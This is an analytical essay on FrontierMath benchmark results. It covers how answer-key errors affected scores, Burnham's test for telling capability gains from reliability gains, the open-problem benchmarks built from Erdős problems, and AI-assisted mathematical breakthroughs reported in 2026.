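The v2 scores of the models Burnham studied give some idea of how much the faults had lowered their scores on v1. Epoch AI's benchmark results page *GPT-5* lists a v2 score of 55% for the model on Tiers 1–3, which is higher than the 50% limit Burnham had inferred for any number of attempts on v1.

Version 2 has 285 private problems in these tiers, so GPT-5's score of 55% means it answered at least 156 correctly. On v1, it had solved only 134 problems across 32 runs. It therefore solved at least 22 problems on v2 that it had failed in all 32 runs, most likely because Epoch had since corrected them. Epoch may have used a higher reasoning setting for the new score, but on v1 the high setting raised the score by only two points.

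Faulty problems could account for most of the rise in GPT-5's score from v1 to v2. If GPT-5 never got credit for a faulty problem in v1, its 85 correct answers in a typical run all came from the roughly 166 sound problems. It would then have scored 51% on those problems, close to the 55% it got on v2. On the same assumption, the 134 problems it solved across 32 runs were about 81% of the sound ones.

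A pass@N curve flattens as the model runs out of problems that can still earn a point, and GPT-5 may have had only about 30 of those left. Burnham took the flattening of GPT-5's curve as evidence that repeated attempts would not enable it to solve the whole benchmark. His runs do show that pass@N on v1 grew more slowly than the logarithm of N, but they don't show whether this was because of the model's limits or the benchmark's errors.

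The 70% estimate for all the models together is harder to test. GPT-5 Pro, which came out ten days before Burnham's essay, scores 56% on v2, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, scores 24%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro*. Both are below 70%, but a single-run score is only a lower bound on what a model could solve with many attempts. On v1, GPT-5's score rose 17 points between one attempt and 32. With the same gain on v2, GPT-5 alone would reach 72%. Repeating Burnham's 32 runs on the corrected problems would test this.

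Burnham's 70% cap applied only to the models that existed in October 2025, so newer models' scores can't settle whether it was right. When v2 came out eight months later, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, which doesn't contradict the cap.

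## What rising scores imply about progress

When a model sets a new record, Burnham asks which problems the extra points came from. If earlier models had solved those problems at least once, the new model is more reliable. If no model had solved them before, he counts the gain as a meaningful advance in capability. He proposed this test in an October 2025 essay for Epoch AI, where he found that models had together solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, nearly twice the best score from a single run.

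Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and existing models have solved 57 of them at least once but no more than 30 in a single run. Two new models, A and B, then each score 50%. A solves only problems from the 57. B solves the same 30 problems as the previous best model, plus 20 of the 43 that no model had solved. The headlines about A and B would be identical, even though A's gain comes only from solving on the first attempt problems that older models solved some of the time.

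The result of the test depends on how often the older models tried. A model that gets each step of Burnham's ten-step problem right 50% of the time solves it on 1 in 1,024 attempts, so there is an 88% chance that all 127 runs in his October collection would miss it. A new model that gets each step right 90% of the time would solve it on about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Under Burnham's test, this would probably count as an advance in capability, although the new model has only become more reliable at steps the old one could already do. On long problems, then, there is no sharp line between gains in capability and gains in reliability.

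### First solutions in Tier 4

By early October 2025, models had solved eight of the 48 private problems in v1 of FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI then compared three expensive models, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy, and GPT-5 Pro solved a ninth. By March 2026, Epoch AI counted 20 solved problems.

| Tier 4 (v1), 48 private problems | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run | 6 (GPT-5 Pro) | 18 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
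| Solved at least once by any model | 9 | 20 |

If GPT-5.4 Pro had merely become reliable on every problem that models had solved by October, it would have scored nine out of 48, or 19%. It scored 18, or 38%, so at least nine of its correct answers were on problems that no model had solved five months earlier. By Burnham's test, most of the gain was in capability.

The choice of starting point matters a great deal, though. GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved 15 problems before GPT-5.4 Pro came out. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, but only one of them, the problem with the forgotten preprint, had never been solved by any model before. Ten runs of GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting produced one more first solution. Most of the first solutions since October came before GPT-5.4's release, and the final rise to the March record came mainly from solving problems more reliably.

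Some of the eleven first solutions may not be evidence of better models. But even without the two problems that Epoch repaired in January, GPT-5.4 Pro solved at least seven new ones in its single run. Web search alone can't explain the rest, because the three models in the October comparison could also use it.

A harder objection is that the October models had few attempts at Tier 4, with only two for GPT-5 Pro. Repeated attempts had added 17 points to GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3, so GPT-5 Pro might have solved several of the "new" problems if Epoch had kept running it. The audit also complicates the count, because Epoch later corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. But errors in an answer key usually cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, not the reverse, so they are unlikely to explain a rising count. The Tier 4 figures support a real advance in capability, but estimating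 its size would require ten more runs of GPT-5 Pro.

### The forecast of 70%

Epoch has published no similar breakdown for Tiers 1–3 since Burnham's essay. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% in March 2026, solving 145 of the 290 private problems. Models had already solved 165 of the 290 by the previous October, and all 145 could be among them. The rise from 29% to 50% could therefore come entirely from greater reliability, or it could include dozens of first solutions.

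Epoch's report on AI in 2030 projected a score of 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. In October, Burnham found this believable because a model that could reliably solve every problem models were on record as having solved would already score 57%. In March, the best score was still 20 points below the forecast. On 12 June, Epoch AI released v2 and reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 87%, which on the face of it fulfilled the forecast.

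But the forecast was about v1, and GPT-5's results show that correcting the problems was enough to raise scores. If models never got credit for a faulty problem, no model could have scored more than about 57% on v1, so the forecast could not have come true. On the same assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro's 145 correct answers were 87% of the roughly 166 sound problems, the same as Claude Fable 5's score on v2. Nearly all of the apparent rise from 50% to 87% in three months could then be due to the corrections. The assumption is extreme, but it gives nearly the right score for GPT-5 on v2.

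Nobody has confirmed the forecast for v1, but it correctly predicted how well models would handle sound problems of this difficulty. It was probably too cautious, because a model may have passed 70% before March. It is still unknown whether scores rose for the reason Burnham gave, which was better reliability on problems models had already solved.

Tier 4 scores have since come close to the maximum or reached it. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, which is 36 of the 41 private problems in v2. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% for that model, or 40 of the 41. The tracker LLM Reference lists an OpenAI model at 100%, one problem more. If Epoch kept its earlier split, it has withheld at least 13 of these problems from OpenAI, so GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least 12 that the company couldn't have trained it on. At most one problem remains unsolved, so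 Burnham's test has nothing left to measure.

### What a saturated benchmark is good for

In the May 2026 podcast for Epoch AI, Burnham said that even a benchmark that models solve completely on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. But he objects to reading too much into that number. A high score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, means that a model can answer self-contained questions like those in GPQA. The benchmark was never meant to measure how much that ability would help a working scientist. Similarly, a high score on FrontierMath means that a model can solve self-contained problems with known, checkable answers.

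Tom Adamczewski, a senior research engineer at Epoch who appeared on the same podcast, was less comfortable with this. He pointed out that it's hard to say which tasks are similar enough to count. He also said that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would answer half of GPQA correctly, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy and society than followed. He suspects that long, messy real-world tasks are inherently hard to turn into a benchmark, and that people will therefore keep overestimating what the next high score means. Burnham replied that the world did react, with enormous investment and fast-growing revenue, and that the benchmarks were a worse guide to the timing of the effects than to their scale.

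The effects in mathematics followed quickly. According to Epoch AI, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026, a month after GPT-5.4 Pro's record. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI. Still, Adamczewski's gap was wide in the spring, when models could already solve half of v1, and much narrower by the end of the summer.

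Daniel Litt gave a more specific explanation for the gap in his January conversation with Burnham for Epoch AI. He said that a question that tests a person's reasoning mostly tests a model's knowledge, because the model already knows the intermediate results that a person would have to discover. He thought that a person who matched the models' FrontierMath scores would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models were not at that point.

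Litt also expected the models' abilities to stay uneven. He found them strong at proving inequalities, where writing code helps, and weak in algebraic geometry, his own field. He thought mathematical talent varies in so many ways that even professional mathematicians overlap very little in what they can prove, and that three or four similar models cover only a small part of the range. Models could score near 100% on FrontierMath and still be uneven, because its problems cover many subjects but are all of one type. A model could solve them all without being able to invent a useful definition or make a good conjecture, two of the things Litt was waiting to see.

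Burnham proposes what to build next in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). He writes that the older tests used text-only tasks that were easy to grade, took an expert a few hours at most, and were ones experts did better than AI. He says new tests have to drop at least one of these conditions.

Dropping the first can take little effort. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part was first used, and the best models got about 40% right. For longer tasks, Burnham suggested a series of games in which a model could improve with practice. Epoch has since built such a test from a long, campaign-style board game. He wrote in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) that models had so far learned little or nothing from repeated play. As an example of how to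 grade difficult work, he pointed to the 2025 olympiad, where the official judges marked AI proofs by the same standards as the students'. The last option is to set problems that no human can solve, and Epoch has built two such benchmarks.

### Tests made of unsolved problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems began as a pilot in January 2026 and had grown to 50 problems by the end of July. Mathematicians have tried and failed to solve each of them, but a program can check a proposed solution, usually by testing whether a mathematical object has the required properties. An editorial board ranks the problems from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough". Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a program could confirm, so a perfect score may be impossible. The first solution to one of these problems meets a stricter version of Burnham's test, because no person had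 solved the problem either.

The first AI solution came from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used the model to settle a conjecture that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 but failed to solve, both then and in several later attempts. Epoch found that three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, could also solve it at least some of the time, so the ability was not limited to one company's models. Brian had put the problem in the lowest category, and in July Epoch removed it from the benchmark after deciding in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. The solution was still new mathematics that Brian planned to publish, but the episode shows how hard it is to rate a problem before anyone has solved it.

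It was also hard to decide who deserved credit for later solutions. In August, a team of three people and Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians had long looked for one of that size. Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. The day before, it had marked another problem as solved by humans, although the team had used AI. That problem asks for a polynomial whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, the Mathieu group M23, and Litt had named it in January as one that would probably need a large, concerted effort. One of its solvers said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

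In the second benchmark, the AI works without a human partner. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

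GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Burnham also report some less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Counting those attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
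|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the last three problems cost more than $300, so the official score partly reflects the budget. But more money didn't help with most of the others. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five solved problems and in none of its 172 attempts at the rest. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

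The score also understates the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find such a proof and run out of money before finishing the Lean version. Still, the gap between 98% on Tier 4 and 3% here is much too large for Lean alone to explain. A model that can solve nearly any problem specialists have already solved may still fail at most of the important problems they haven't.

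### Familiar ideas and famous problems

In his August essay for Epoch AI, Burnham asked whether AI can have new ideas. His impression from mathematicians' comments was that AI's insights so far were all of a kind that "humans can and do regularly come up with". Bloom agreed, writing in his comments on Open Problems for Epoch AI that AI had worked with existing techniques, "often in creative and unexpected ways", and had been very good at connecting subjects that specialists keep apart. The unit distance result, for example, applied tools from algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes a mathematician who thought that result showed AI could have "original ingenious ideas".

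Much bigger results followed in the autumn. On 20 November, the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. In December, GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Open Problems includes an equivalent problem.

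These results came sooner than some careful forecasters expected. In January, Litt had predicted that within ten years AI would solve none of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, on its own. Alpöge's part in the proof may mean this prediction still holds. But Litt had also expected people and machines together to solve at most one in that time, and they solved one within ten months. In the summer, the mathematician Dan Romik predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year, but expected the breakthroughs to be short proofs, mostly counterexamples and rare objects. The four-dimensional result fits the part about counterexamples and rare objects, since it disproves a conjecture by constructing unusual spaces, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not. Romik had used the hypothesis as an example of what Open Problems can't measure, because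 a program could check a counterexample to it but not an ordinary proof.

Neither result directly refutes Burnham's impression, which concerned the kind of ideas AI has, not the fame of the problems it solves. Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could combine known techniques in a new way. Bloom and Litt both think the best evidence of a new idea is whether other mathematicians use it to prove things, which may take years. However, Burnham's observation is now much weaker evidence about the limits of AI. In August, it was reasonable to infer from it that the deepest problems would require a more inventive system. If the autumn proofs turn out to use only familiar kinds of ideas, then such ideas were enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

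Epoch has published no response by Burnham to these proofs. Its index of mathematics work lists nothing by him after the Erdős announcement of 1 September. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra later that month quotes his most recent public comment, without context: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." Given his essay in May, he probably meant the end of tests whose answers people already know.
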